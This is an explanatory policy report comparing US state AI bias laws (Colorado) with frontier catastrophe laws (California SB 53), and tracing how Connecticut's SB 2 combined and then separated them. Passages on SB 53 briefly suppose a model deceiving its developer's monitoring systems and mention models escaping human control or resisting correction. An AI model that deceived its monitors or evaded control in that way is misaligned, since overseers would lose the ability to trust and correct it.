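# Bias rules and catastrophe rules in US state AI bills: when they were combined, when they were separated, and what survived

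## Two kinds of AI rule and how they differ

Since 2023, US state legislatures have debated two kinds of rules for artificial intelligence. Bias rules are meant to prevent or reveal unlawful discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions about people, such as who gets an interview or a mortgage. Catastrophe rules are meant to prevent or reveal mass death, or damage on the scale of a billion dollars, from very capable AI models.

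Both kinds of rule are a fairly small part of state AI legislation. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a survey for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, counted 210 bills in 42 states in 2025 that could affect how private companies build or use AI. About 11 percent dealt with high-risk or automated decisions and about 3 percent with frontier or foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. The rest covered chatbots, health care, labels on generated content, government's own use of AI and other subjects. About 9 percent of the 210 bills became law.

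### A hiring tool and its impact assessment

Colorado passed the first broad bias law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before its duties took effect. Its text is still the best example of how such a rule works. Suppose a software company sells a supermarket chain a tool that ranks job applications, and store managers interview the top twenty. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a hiring decision is a consequential decision, meaning one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The ranking is a "substantial factor" in that decision because an AI system generates the ranking, the managers rely on it, and it can change who gets the job. That makes the tool a high-risk AI system. The software company is its developer and the supermarket chain is its deployer.

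Both companies owe applicants reasonable care against foreseeable algorithmic discrimination: unlawful different treatment or impact on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. The developer starts the paperwork. It gives the chain a summary of the training data, the tool's known limitations, an account of how it tested for discrimination before the sale, and instructions for use and monitoring. The chain, or a contractor it hires, then writes the impact assessment. It repeats the exercise at least once a year, and within ninety days of any substantial modification. The assessment has to contain:

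- the tool's purpose, intended uses and benefits;
- any foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps taken against it;
- the categories of data that go in and the outputs that come out;
- any data the chain used to customise the tool;
- the measures of performance and the known limitations;
- what the chain tells applicants about the tool;
- how the chain monitors the tool once it is in use.

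For example, if the tool penalizes gaps in work history, the assessment should record that this may rank mothers lower and what the chain did about it. The act requires no statistical test or independent auditor, though the attorney general could add requirements by rule.

Few people read the completed assessment. The chain must keep it on file for at least three years after it stops using the tool. The attorney general may demand a copy, but the assessment is exempt from the state's open records law. A rejected applicant instead gets notice that an AI system was involved, the main reasons for the decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a human where feasible. Applicants to small firms might see more. An employer with fewer than fifty staff can skip the assessment if it uses the tool as intended and does not train it on its own data, but it must then show consumers any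 comparable assessment that the developer supplied.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect in January 2027 and requires no impact assessment. It keeps notice, explanation, correction and human review. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that it also drops the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law is therefore bias-focused in a weaker sense, because an explanation may reveal discrimination but companies don't have to look for it.

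### A frontier model and its three documents

California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the natural example of a catastrophe rule. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The act applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computer operations, including later fine-tuning. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and 100,000 such chips running at full speed would take about twelve days.

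A company with revenue above $500 million a year is a "large" developer and has the full set of duties. Before it releases such a model, it must have a frontier framework on its website, a document on how it identifies and manages catastrophic risk. The framework describes the capability thresholds the company uses, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), and how it handles risks from models used only in-house. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published such a framework in December 2025. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and sabotage by the AI or loss of control over it. The company chooses its own thresholds, but the act requires it to follow its framework, review it every year, and publish a justification within thirty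 days of any material change.

Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model escaping human control.

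The company must publish a transparency report by release day. The report includes routine information such as supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes what kind of information it removed and why.

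Suppose that three months later engineers discover the model deceiving the company's monitoring systems, outside any test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. That is a critical safety incident, and the company has fifteen days to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If someone's life is in imminent danger, the company has twenty-four hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal for these reports, which members of the public can also use. CalMatters (2025), a news site that covers state politics, explained that the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests and that they go to legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions. From 2027, Cal OES will publish an anonymised summary.

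Of the act's four kinds of incident, all except deception require a death, an injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. This requirement excludes many incidents. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the act did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, called that a mistake.

### Five points of comparison

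| | Bias-focused provision (Colorado, 2024) | Catastrophe-focused provision (California, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Unlawful different treatment or impact in decisions about people | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Regulated party | Developers, and many thousands of deployers | A handful of developers |
| Trigger | A use: the system makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one | A quantity: more than 10^26 operations in training |
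| Evidence | An impact assessment of a system in its setting | A framework, a transparency report and incident reports about a model |
| Enforcer | The attorney general alone | The attorney general alone |

The two definitions of harm barely overlap. A ranking tool could discriminate against a million applicants without causing any deaths or property damage, so it would pose no catastrophic risk under California's definition. A model that helps someone build a pathogen has not discriminated against anyone by doing so. Drafters who want a single duty to cover both harms have to broaden one definition or write a new one.

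However, the same software can trigger both kinds of rule. If the supermarket chain builds its ranking on a frontier model, the California act covers the model's maker because of the model's size, and a law like Colorado's covers the chain because of how it uses the model. Colorado's law exempts chatbots with a suitable use policy, unless the chatbot becomes a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

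A trigger based on a count of operations is easy to check but goes out of date, so the California Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change it. A trigger based on use is harder to define. *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024) describes a standoff over how large a part the software must play in a decision. Industry representatives fear that a loose test would cover spreadsheets and scheduling tools, while civil-rights groups fear that a strict one would let a company avoid the rule by having a person rubber-stamp the computer's choice. The compromise was "substantial factor", which neither side liked.

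The difference in who is regulated probably matters most for the politics. Banks, hospitals, landlords and employers of every size have a direct stake in a bias bill, but few of them have one in a frontier bill.

The two kinds of rule differ less in enforcement than one might expect. Colorado's act ruled out private lawsuits under it. California's penalty clause, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces, also excludes them, because only the attorney general can sue. The clause applies only to large developers and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

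### Where the two debates began

Bias rules developed from civil-rights and employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a hiring test can be unlawful even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate, if the test screens out a protected group and has no proper connection to the job. The word "impact" in definitions of algorithmic discrimination comes from that ruling.

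In the 2010s researchers and journalists began asking the same question about software. ProPublica's 2016 investigation of a score that courts used to predict reoffending started a long argument about what makes a score fair. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down women's CVs. Demands for audits followed, and New York City's Local Law 144 required employers to commission one before using certain hiring tools. Compliance looks poor. Rice and colleagues cite a study of 391 employers that found 18 posted audit reports and 13 of the required notices. Some of those employers may have had no covered tool, since the law applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Civil-rights groups object to narrow tests like this one because they leave some tools uncovered.

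Catastrophe rules are newer than bias rules. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within weeks an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. DLA Piper (2025) notes that California adopted the same threshold, although the order has since been rescinded, and that the threshold in the European Union's AI Act is ten times lower. California's legislators also built on frontier frameworks, which their findings in Senate Bill 53 describe as an existing voluntary practice that not every developer followed consistently.

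Biden's order covered both concerns but under separate rules, with one section on civil rights and another on powerful models.

### The path of a state bill

The procedure differs from state to state, but a few steps recur. A legislator introduces a bill, which gets a number and goes to a committee. The committee can amend the bill or replace its whole text with a committee substitute that keeps the number. The full chamber can then make floor amendments before voting, and the other chamber repeats the process. Colorado prints the stages separately. Its General Assembly issued a "preamended" version of its 2024 bill, with committee changes that the floor had not yet adopted.

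A bill's contents can change while its number stays the same, so any statement that a bill did or did not contain a certain kind of rule needs to specify the version. Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 53 in January 2025. In July, his press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the amendments that turned it into a transparency bill for the largest AI companies.

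A bill that passes both chambers goes to the governor, who signs or vetoes it. Legislatures can usually override a veto with a large enough majority, but they rarely do. In New York, the governor can also sign a bill in return for the legislature's promise to pass a chapter amendment, a follow-up law that makes the changes they have agreed on.

Opponents can often still change or replace an act after it is signed, because many acts take effect a year or more later. The main duties in Colorado's 2024 act were due to begin in February 2026, but the legislature postponed them and then replaced the act. The replacement was introduced on May 1, 2026 and signed on May 14, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

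### Were the two joined?

Bundling means joining bias rules and catastrophe rules so that what happens to one affects what happens to the other. Did states bundle them, and where they did, did it help or hurt either kind of rule?

States have often kept bias rules and catastrophe rules in separate bills, even though the same legislatures took up both subjects in the same few years, often with the same vocabulary of risk and assessment. Gluck and colleagues observed that policymakers in 2025 treated frontier bills separately from bills about discriminatory outcomes. California, New York and Illinois, the three states that the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares, all passed their frontier laws as separate bills. Connecticut, however, put both kinds of rule into one act in 2026.

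## What counts as bundling

Two rules were bundled if the failure of one would have changed how the other fared. This can't be tested directly, so the evidence has to be a link through which one rule could have affected the other. The link may be a sentence in the law, a single vote, a deal between legislators, a shared set of supporters or a threat from the federal government. These five links correspond to five forms of bundling, which differ in how hard it is to separate the two rules.

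### Five forms, from tightest to loosest

A common duty is one legal obligation that covers both kinds of harm. A law requiring developers to assess every model once a year for risks of discrimination and mass death would create one. Whether a duty is common depends on the sentence that creates the obligation and the definitions it relies on. If a company could satisfy the law on both harms with the same assessment, the duty is common. Connecticut's 2024 bill is the main candidate. A preamble that mentions both harms doesn't count, because it creates no obligation.

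An omnibus act keeps the two rules in separate chapters, each with its own definitions and duties, as Connecticut's 2026 act does. Either chapter would still work if the other were deleted. Procedure joins them, because legislators and the governor have to accept or reject the act as a whole. The final text and the roll call are enough to identify this form. The date of the merger also matters, because chapters combined in the last week of a session could have passed or failed separately until then.

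Legislators can also negotiate separate bills together in one session. For example, a leader might promise a floor vote on a frontier bill if its supporters accept a weaker bias bill. The texts may not show this unless one bill takes effect only if the other passes. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a sponsor's description of the deal, matching amendments on the same day, or a veto message in which the governor gives one bill as a reason for rejecting the other. Leaders also link two bills when they drop one to save the other, even though only one becomes law.

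A still looser form of bundling is when the same coalition campaigns for separate bills, so a defeat on one may leave it with less money, staff or goodwill for the other. Overlap between the bills' lists of supporters is weak evidence of this, because some unions and consumer groups back many technology bills. One check is to compare the frontier bill's supporters with those of an unrelated technology bill from the same session. If that overlap is as large as the overlap with the bias bill, the bias and frontier camps have no special alliance. A joint letter on both bills would be better evidence, as would a group making its support for one conditional on the other.

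In the loosest form of bundling, the states do nothing to join the rules, but a single federal measure threatens both, such as a bill in Congress that would displace state AI laws in general. The measure's scope clause and exemptions determine which laws it covers. If it covers both a law like Colorado's and a law like California's, people who care about only one of them have a reason to defend the other.

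### Coincidence and shared wording

Two bills are not a bundle just because they are in the same legislature in the same year. State legislators introduced so many AI bills in 2025 that some states were bound to have a bias bill and a catastrophe bill pending at the same time. Separate sponsors, separate committees and unrelated amendments point to coincidence. If one bill fails and nobody working on the other changes their plans, that also points to coincidence.

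Shared wording may show that drafters read the same documents or each other's bills, but it doesn't make one bill's survival depend on another's. Colorado's 2024 act refers companies to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. A frontier bill could cite the same guide simply because its drafters wanted a standard that companies already knew. If the legislature then repealed the 2024 act, the frontier law would be unaffected.

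### Logrolls and riders

Scholars of legislatures distinguish two kinds of package that carry an unpopular measure into law. In a logroll, each part lacks a majority alone, but the parts pass together. In a rider, a part that would fail alone is attached to one that would pass. Michael Gilbert's *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (2006) illustrates both with small imaginary legislatures. The figures below apply his numbers to a bias rule and a frontier rule. Each figure is what a legislator gains or loses if the measure becomes law, and a legislator votes yes on anything above zero.

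| | Bias rule | Frontier rule | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator 1 | +20 | −2 | +18 |
| Legislator 2 | −3 | +20 | +17 |
| Legislator 3 | −2 | −3 | −5 |

If the legislature votes on the rules separately, each loses by two votes to one. The package passes by two to one, because legislators 1 and 2 each get something they want badly in return for something they mildly dislike. If a large AI company then opens an office in legislator 1's district, and the frontier rule's value to that legislator falls from −2 to −25, the package becomes worth −5 to legislator 1 and fails by two to one. The bias rule therefore fails too, as it would have in a separate vote.

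A logroll can pass and still do more harm than good. In one variant of Gilbert's example, legislator 3 loses 20 from one measure and 30 from the other. The vote doesn't change, but the three legislators together are now worse off by 15. Legislator 3 would then have good reason to offer legislator 2 a favour worth more than 17 to abandon the deal. Gilbert expects such counter-offers to succeed when bargaining is easy and to fail when time is short. A well-organised opponent of either half of a combined AI bill can therefore break up the whole trade.

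Legislators can make the same trade across two bills, but the second bill may never reach a vote, or the other side may break the deal once its own bill has passed. According to Gilbert, this risk is why legislators prefer to put both parts in one bill.

A rider can pass without legislators trading votes. Gilbert imagines ten legislators, three of whom sit on the committee that controls the bill. In this example the frontier rule is the popular part, though the two rules could be swapped. The seven ordinary members each gain 5 from the frontier rule and lose 4 from the bias rule, while the three committee members like both. The bias rule would lose seven to three by itself, so the committee adds it to the frontier bill and sends the package to the floor under rules that forbid amendments. Each of the seven gains 1 overall, and the package passes unanimously. If they had lost 6 from the bias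 rule instead of 4, they would have voted no, and a frontier rule that every member wanted would have failed because the bias rule was attached. Bundling is therefore a greater risk for supporters of a popular bill than for supporters of a bill that was going to fail.

Under Gilbert's distinction, people who vote for a logroll get something in return for accepting the part they dislike, whereas the seven who accept the rider get nothing. He proposes that a court ask whether each component of an act would win a majority on a separate vote, assuming legislators kept their promises to one another. Any component that would not is a rider.

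Richard Briffault (2019), in *The Single-Subject Rule*, doubts that anyone can reliably tell logrolls from riders. Sponsors often don't know before the vote whether they have a majority. If they accept an amendment that might bring in a few more votes, it could be either a logroll or a rider, depending on whether the bill already had a majority. A provision's earlier failure as a separate bill doesn't settle the matter. His objection is convincing, and it applies equally to AI bills. Calling a chapter a rider requires evidence of how members would have voted on it alone. Gilbert also notes that legislators sometimes combine measures that would each pass, just to save time.

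The main study of omnibus bills, Glen Krutz's *Hitching a Ride* (2001), covers Congress. It describes a popular core, often a budget measure, to which party leaders attach proposals that would have trouble passing alone. Of 3,190 seriously considered bills from 1979 to 1994, 16 percent were attached to omnibus bills. Nearly all the omnibus bills Krutz identified became law, while most ordinary bills fail. This success rate doesn't show how bundling would affect an arbitrary pair of measures, because leaders choose the contents of these packages to help them pass. A state AI bill also lacks the kind of core that makes a federal budget bill so hard to vote down.

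Krutz counts a bill as omnibus only if it is unusually long and covers at least three of nineteen broad policy topics, or ten narrower ones. An act with one chapter on discrimination and one on frontier models might not qualify. His account of the veto applies better to AI acts. In the mid-1980s President Reagan threatened to veto a bill to keep the Small Business Administration going. Congress put the measure in a larger bill that he otherwise favoured, and he signed it. Most governors must also accept or reject an AI act as a whole because, as Gilbert notes, all but one of the governors who can veto single items can do so only in spending bills.

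### Could a state constitution forbid a joint bill?

Many state constitutions limit each bill to one subject, largely to prevent logrolls and riders. CSG Midwest's *In the Midwest, every state constitution has a ‘single subject’ rule* (2024) counts 43 states with some version of the rule. The rule seriously threatens only one of the five forms, the omnibus act. A common duty is easier to defend as one subject because it is a single provision, and trading votes across separate bills does not put two subjects in one bill.

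Nobody has defined a "subject". Briffault found that courts have accepted "land", "education" and "public safety", while Pennsylvania's rejected "municipalities" and Maryland's rejected the general regulation of corporations. Utah's supreme court upheld an education act that merged fourteen bills. Most courts say they will defer to the legislature, and challenges usually fail. Gilbert read the cases from three states and found that challenges succeeded 22 percent of the time in Nevada, 14 percent in South Carolina and 7 percent in Utah. A legislature that loses in court may still be able to pass the same provisions separately, as Oklahoma's did with 23 bills after the state's supreme court struck down a broad law on civil lawsuits.

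Colorado has a general rule. According to the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services' *Bill Titles* (2024), courts will void a law for breaking it only in the most extreme case, but legislators enforce it strictly on pending bills. A bill's title fixes its subject, and nobody may broaden the title beyond the bill as introduced. In the office's example, a bill "concerning fruit" can take an amendment on oranges, but a bill "concerning apples" cannot. Sponsors often ask for a narrow title to keep unwanted amendments out.

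Colorado's 2024 act was titled "Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems". A chapter on pathogens and loss of control would have fitted badly under that title, and an opponent could have objected to it. A bill "concerning artificial intelligence" could have covered much more. The Denver Gazette (2023) reported a similar objection to a bill on reproductive health care, whose sponsors called the problem a drafting error and planned to fix it by amendment.

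A Colorado bill can violate the single-subject rule even if its title is broad. Julie Pelegrin's *Single Subject Requirement Prevents a Multitude of Evils* describes a 1987 bill with 46 sections, all meant to leave the state with more money to spend. The state supreme court agreed that every section related to revenue but still found more than one subject. An opponent of a joint AI act could similarly argue that hiring tools and bioweapons have only software in common. That argument would probably fail if both chapters regulated AI developers, because the chapters would be much more closely connected than the sections of the 1987 bill.

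Illinois requires a "natural and logical connection" between the parts of a bill. In *People v. Cervantes* (1999), its supreme court struck down a law that combined measures against neighbourhood crime with rules for private providers of welfare services. In *Wirtz v. Quinn* (2011), which Briffault discusses at length, it upheld a law that covered video gambling, online lottery tickets and weight limits for trucks, because all of it helped to pay for construction projects. Given that ruling, the court would be unlikely to reject a bill for combining two chapters on AI.

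California's constitution also limits a statute to one subject, which its title must express. In *Harbor v. Deukmejian* (1987), the state supreme court held that a wide-ranging bill tied to the budget broke this rule. It warned that reading "one subject" loosely would weaken the governor's veto. The regulation of AI developers is a far narrower subject than the state's finances, so a carefully titled joint bill would probably survive in California too.

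New York's single-subject rule, in Article III, section 15 of its constitution, applies only to private and local bills, so it doesn't cover a statewide AI law. Briffault finds this limit in just two states.

Gilbert lists Connecticut among the seven states with no single-subject rule. Senator Frantz tried to create one by statute with the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Restricting Proposed Legislation to a Single Subject Matter* (2011). He tried again in 2013, but the bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *An Act Restricting Proposed Legislation To A Single Subject Matter* (2013). Connecticut legislators routinely combine bills. Inside Investigator's *Over 100 bill concepts incorporated into other legislation* (2024) reports that they folded at least 122 bills into 33 others in 2024.

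Connecticut's constitution allowed the legislature to combine bias and catastrophe rules, which probably made the 2026 act easier to assemble. But New York's legislature was just as free to pass a joint act, and it passed its frontier law separately. Connecticut's habit of packaging measures together may have mattered more than its constitution.

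## One duty for many harms: Connecticut, 2024 and 2025

In February 2024 Connecticut's legislature took up a bill that would have given AI developers a single duty to guard against both discrimination and physical injury. Its sponsor, Democratic state senator James Maroney, tried to pass it that year and again in 2025. Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, opposed it both times. By the second attempt the bill no longer contained that duty, and its remaining rules for makers of general-purpose models mostly supported the bias rules.

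### Section 4 of the first draft

The first printed version of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), better known as Senate Bill 2, contained a bias law in sections 2 and 3 much like the one Colorado passed that May. The Connecticut duties were to begin in July 2025. Software that did not make a decision itself was covered only if it was a "controlling factor" in the decision, which sounds harder to meet than Colorado's "substantial factor".

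Section 4 covered generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, and its duties began in January 2026. Developers of these systems had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from any foreseeable risk of:

- unfair or deceptive trade practices;
- unlawful disparate impact;
- emotional, financial, mental, physical or reputational injury for which state law offers a remedy;
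- offensive intrusion on their privacy, again where state law offers a remedy;
- harm to intellectual property rights.

Disparate impact is the kind of discrimination at issue in *Griggs*. The same sentence therefore covered both a model whose advice leads landlords to reject minority tenants and one that outputs instructions to mix dangerous chemicals.

Makers of general-purpose models had further duties to reduce the same five risks, examine their data sources for bias, and build in safeguards against illegal output. They also had to achieve "appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity" throughout the model's life, and assess this through methods such as independent expert evaluation. The bill didn't define corrigibility, which in AI safety research means that a system doesn't resist when people correct it or shut it down.

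Finally, developers of generative systems had to write an impact assessment, separate from the one deployers wrote under section 3. For a chatbot that gives advice on any subject, the developer had to evaluate whether it could harm people's health or safety and whether it could lead to unlawful discrimination. A finding that the chatbot sometimes recommends fatal drug doses would go in the same document as a finding that it suggests lower salaries to women. This was a common duty, because an assessment that ignored either risk would have been incomplete.

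The duty was fairly weak. The bill set no deadline for the assessment. The attorney general could have demanded a copy during an investigation, but it would have been exempt from the state's freedom of information law, so the public would not have seen it.

### The European text

The clause on corrigibility came from the European Parliament's own version of the European Union's AI Act. Parliament adopted that version in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Article 28b set duties for providers of foundation models. Connecticut's bill matches that article closely in some places and differs from it in others.

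| | European Parliament, June 2023 | Connecticut, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualities a model must reach | "performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity" | The same six, in the same order |
| Methods of assessment | "model evaluation with the involvement of independent experts, documented analysis, and extensive testing" | "model evaluation involving independent experts, documented analysis and extensive testing" |
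| Stages of work | "conceptualisation, design, and development" | "conceptualization, design and development" |
| Risks to reduce | Health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law | The five harms listed above |
| Open-source models | Covered | Exempt from the duties on general-purpose models if the weights are public |

Connecticut's drafters copied the passage, or copied something that already contained it, because the same six qualities, three methods and three stages would not appear in both texts by chance. They replaced the European list of risks with wrongs that American courts already deal with, and left out duties on energy use, quality management and registration in a European database.

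The passage had appeared about six weeks earlier in the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 747* (2024), which Delegate Maldonado filed on January 9. Both state bills change the European wording in the same small ways. For example, they have "involving independent experts" where the European text has "with the involvement of", and "including" where it has "such as". Two drafters adapting the European text independently would be unlikely to make the same changes, so either Connecticut's drafters used Virginia's bill or both states worked from a common American draft.

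Virginia's version also appears hastily adapted. It required developers to reduce "the reasonably foreseeable risks described in this section", but the section listed no risks apart from the subjects that an impact assessment had to cover. Connecticut's five harms filled that gap. Virginia's impact assessment had to cover how many people were likely to suffer harm, how far they depended on the system, and whether the outcome was easy to reverse. These subjects also came from the European proposal, where they were criteria for officials deciding which uses of AI to add to the high-risk list. The Virginia bill turned them into questions for companies. Connecticut kept the question about dependence and dropped the one about the number of people affected, which was the only one that concerned the scale of a disaster.

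### Maroney's working group

Maroney had built a network of state legislators that could spread a draft like this to other states. Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers* reports that he first described plans for the group in May 2023, and that it grew from more than 60 lawmakers to over 200, from at least 45 states. By October 2023, according to Axios' *California leads the country in AI regulation* (2023), about 90 legislators and staff from some 30 states were meeting every two weeks to write a bill template with common definitions. Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024) reports that the group helped create Senate Bill 2, and that its members wanted to avoid the patchwork of state rules that technology companies had warned about.

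The European wording therefore most likely reached both states through the group, although no published draft proves it. The Future of Privacy Forum, which organised the meetings, denied writing any bills. In Tech Policy Press' *2025 May Be the Year of AI Legislation*, it described itself as a neutral facilitator that did not press lawmakers to take a particular approach.

Lawmakers in the group promised draft model bills for 2025 in an open letter, published by IAPP as *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, but added that a model from one member did not imply endorsement by the others. In February 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum announced on its *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* page that it no longer coordinated the group, and in April Maroney called the effort "on pause".

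### Was section 4 a catastrophe rule?

The bill arguably covered catastrophic risks. California's 2025 act lists escape from human control as a danger, and a corrigible model is by definition one that people can still correct. The general duty of care was also broad enough to cover catastrophes. A model that helps someone release a pathogen creates a risk of physical injury to consumers, so its developer would have had to take reasonable care against that risk, even though the bill never mentioned pathogens.

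Section 4 was stricter than California's act in one respect. California requires a large developer to follow a framework that the company writes itself. Connecticut's first draft would have required the model to reach an appropriate level of safety, and the attorney general could have argued in court that it had not.

But the bill had no threshold of scale. It did not mention mass casualties, large financial losses or the amount of computation used in training. A start-up with a small general-purpose model would have had the same duties as OpenAI. "Consumers" meant residents of Connecticut, and the injuries it covered were those for which someone could already sue.

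The exemptions also make little sense in a law against catastrophe. The definition of a general-purpose model excluded models used for development, prototyping and research before release, so the rule would not have covered a dangerous model that was never released. California's frontier frameworks do cover risks from models that a company uses only in-house. Connecticut also exempted open-source models with public weights from the corrigibility clause. This is an odd exemption from a duty about correction, because a developer can no longer withdraw or correct every copy of a model once other people have copied its weights.

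The enforcement rules also suited bias better than catastrophe. A developer had a defence if it followed a recognised risk framework, encouraged feedback, found the violation through that feedback or its own testing, fixed it within sixty days, and gave the attorney general evidence that it had mitigated any harm. A company could do all this after finding that its chatbot gave worse mortgage advice to one ethnic group, but it could mitigate little of the harm after a mass poisoning.

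On balance, section 4 was a general safety provision rather than a catastrophe provision. Its drafters wrote it with ordinary injuries in mind, and although it might have helped to prevent a catastrophe, so might many product safety rules. Connecticut's first draft is therefore better evidence that legislators can combine bias rules with general safety rules than that they combined them with frontier rules.

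Covering many harms with one duty can also make the duty less precise. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* criticised the European article as too broad and too vague to comply with, and counted six uses of "appropriate" in it. Connecticut's equivalent passage has four. A company can at least compare how often a hiring tool recommends men and women. The bill offered no comparable measure of how corrigible a chatbot should be, and a developer that guessed wrong would have lost the legal presumption that it had used reasonable care.

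### How the common duty disappeared

The common duty did not survive the committee stage. A substitute bill, which the Connecticut General Assembly (2024) printed under the same title, kept the bias rules but replaced section 4. The list of five harms, the corrigibility clause and the joint impact assessment were all gone. Developers of general-purpose models instead had to:

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation;
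- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its limits and meet their own duties;
- have a policy on respecting copyright law;
- publish a detailed summary of the content used in training.

The substitute's four duties also came from Europe, closely following the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. European Union negotiators had agreed on the final Act in December 2023, two months before Connecticut's first draft, and had left out the corrigibility clause. Connecticut's drafters had started from an outdated European text and then moved to the current one, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was a concession to critics in Connecticut.

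Connecticut's substitute adopted the final European act's paperwork requirements for general-purpose models but left out its stronger duties for models with "systemic risk", a category that the act presumes to include any model above its computation threshold. The makers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. These duties are the nearest European equivalent to an American frontier law. By leaving them out, the substitute moved further away from a catastrophe rule just when a ready-made one was available.

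The bias duty, meanwhile, became broader. Under section 2 of the first draft, only developers of high-risk systems had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. The substitute extended this duty to "each developer" and defined developers to include makers of general-purpose models. A company like OpenAI would have owed Connecticut residents a duty of care about discrimination, but no longer one about physical injury. The substitute also gave the state's civil-rights agency, the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, a role in enforcement.

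The 2025 bill reduced the duties on general-purpose models again. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 2*, the version that came out of committee that spring, applied them only to models that a high-risk system could use. The model's developer had to supply the documents that a deployer needed for its impact assessment, plus any others reasonably necessary to understand the model's outputs and monitor its performance. If a bank built a lending tool on a general-purpose model, the model's developer would have helped the bank assess the risk of discrimination. The developer had no duty to assess whether the model could cause any other harm. The bill also dropped the requirements for a copyright policy and a public summary of training content.

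A small part of the wider duty remained. A company that used a model only internally could be exempt from the documentation, but it then had to maintain a general risk management framework. The bill did not limit this framework to discrimination, but named no other risk that it had to cover.

The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025) covers 28 sections. Besides the bias rules, they include an online AI academy, a "regulatory sandbox" for testing new products, a computing cluster for medical research, and a new crime of distributing fake intimate images. In its committee report, the Connecticut General Assembly (2025) presented several of these programmes as ways to promote innovation. The omnibus bill thus combined bias rules with economic development rather than frontier safety. The OLR analysis also shows that the regulatory part had come to focus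 overwhelmingly on bias. Developers and deployers had to report to the attorney general if a system discriminated against at least 1,000 consumers, but they had no equivalent duty for any other kind of harm.

### Two Senate votes and two veto threats

The Senate passed the 2024 bill on April 24. In *Setting the Stage*, published after the vote, the Future of Privacy Forum called it a groundbreaking step and singled out its safeguards against algorithmic discrimination. The bill then failed in the House. It had passed the Senate easily but stalled when Lamont threatened a veto, according to *The Return of Connecticut’s SB 2* (2025) by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

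Governor Lamont feared that Connecticut would hold back innovation if it regulated private companies ahead of other states. In 2023, Axios reported, he had signed a law that required impact assessments and an inventory for the state government's own use of AI. He objected to putting similar burdens on business rather than to AI rules or impact assessments as such.

The same disagreement returned in 2025. The General Law Committee, which handles consumer protection, approved both Maroney's bill and a rival one. MultiState's *Dueling Approaches Shape Connecticut's AI Policy* described the choice as whether Connecticut should lead on regulation or wait for more agreement among the states to avoid seeming hostile to the industry. In April, according to Privacy Daily's *Conn Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI Privacy Bills* (2025), Maroney said that Lamont still opposed the bill as written,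 but hoped to find a middle ground by mid-May.

Maroney sought a middle ground by cutting the bill. On May 14, the Senate passed what MultiState's *Connecticut’s AI Bill Sheds Major Mandates* (2025) called a stripped-down version, which Maroney hoped the governor would accept. Supporters still presented it mainly as a bias bill. The Connecticut Senate Democrats (2025) cited hiring algorithms that discriminated by age and lending algorithms that charged higher interest rates because of race.

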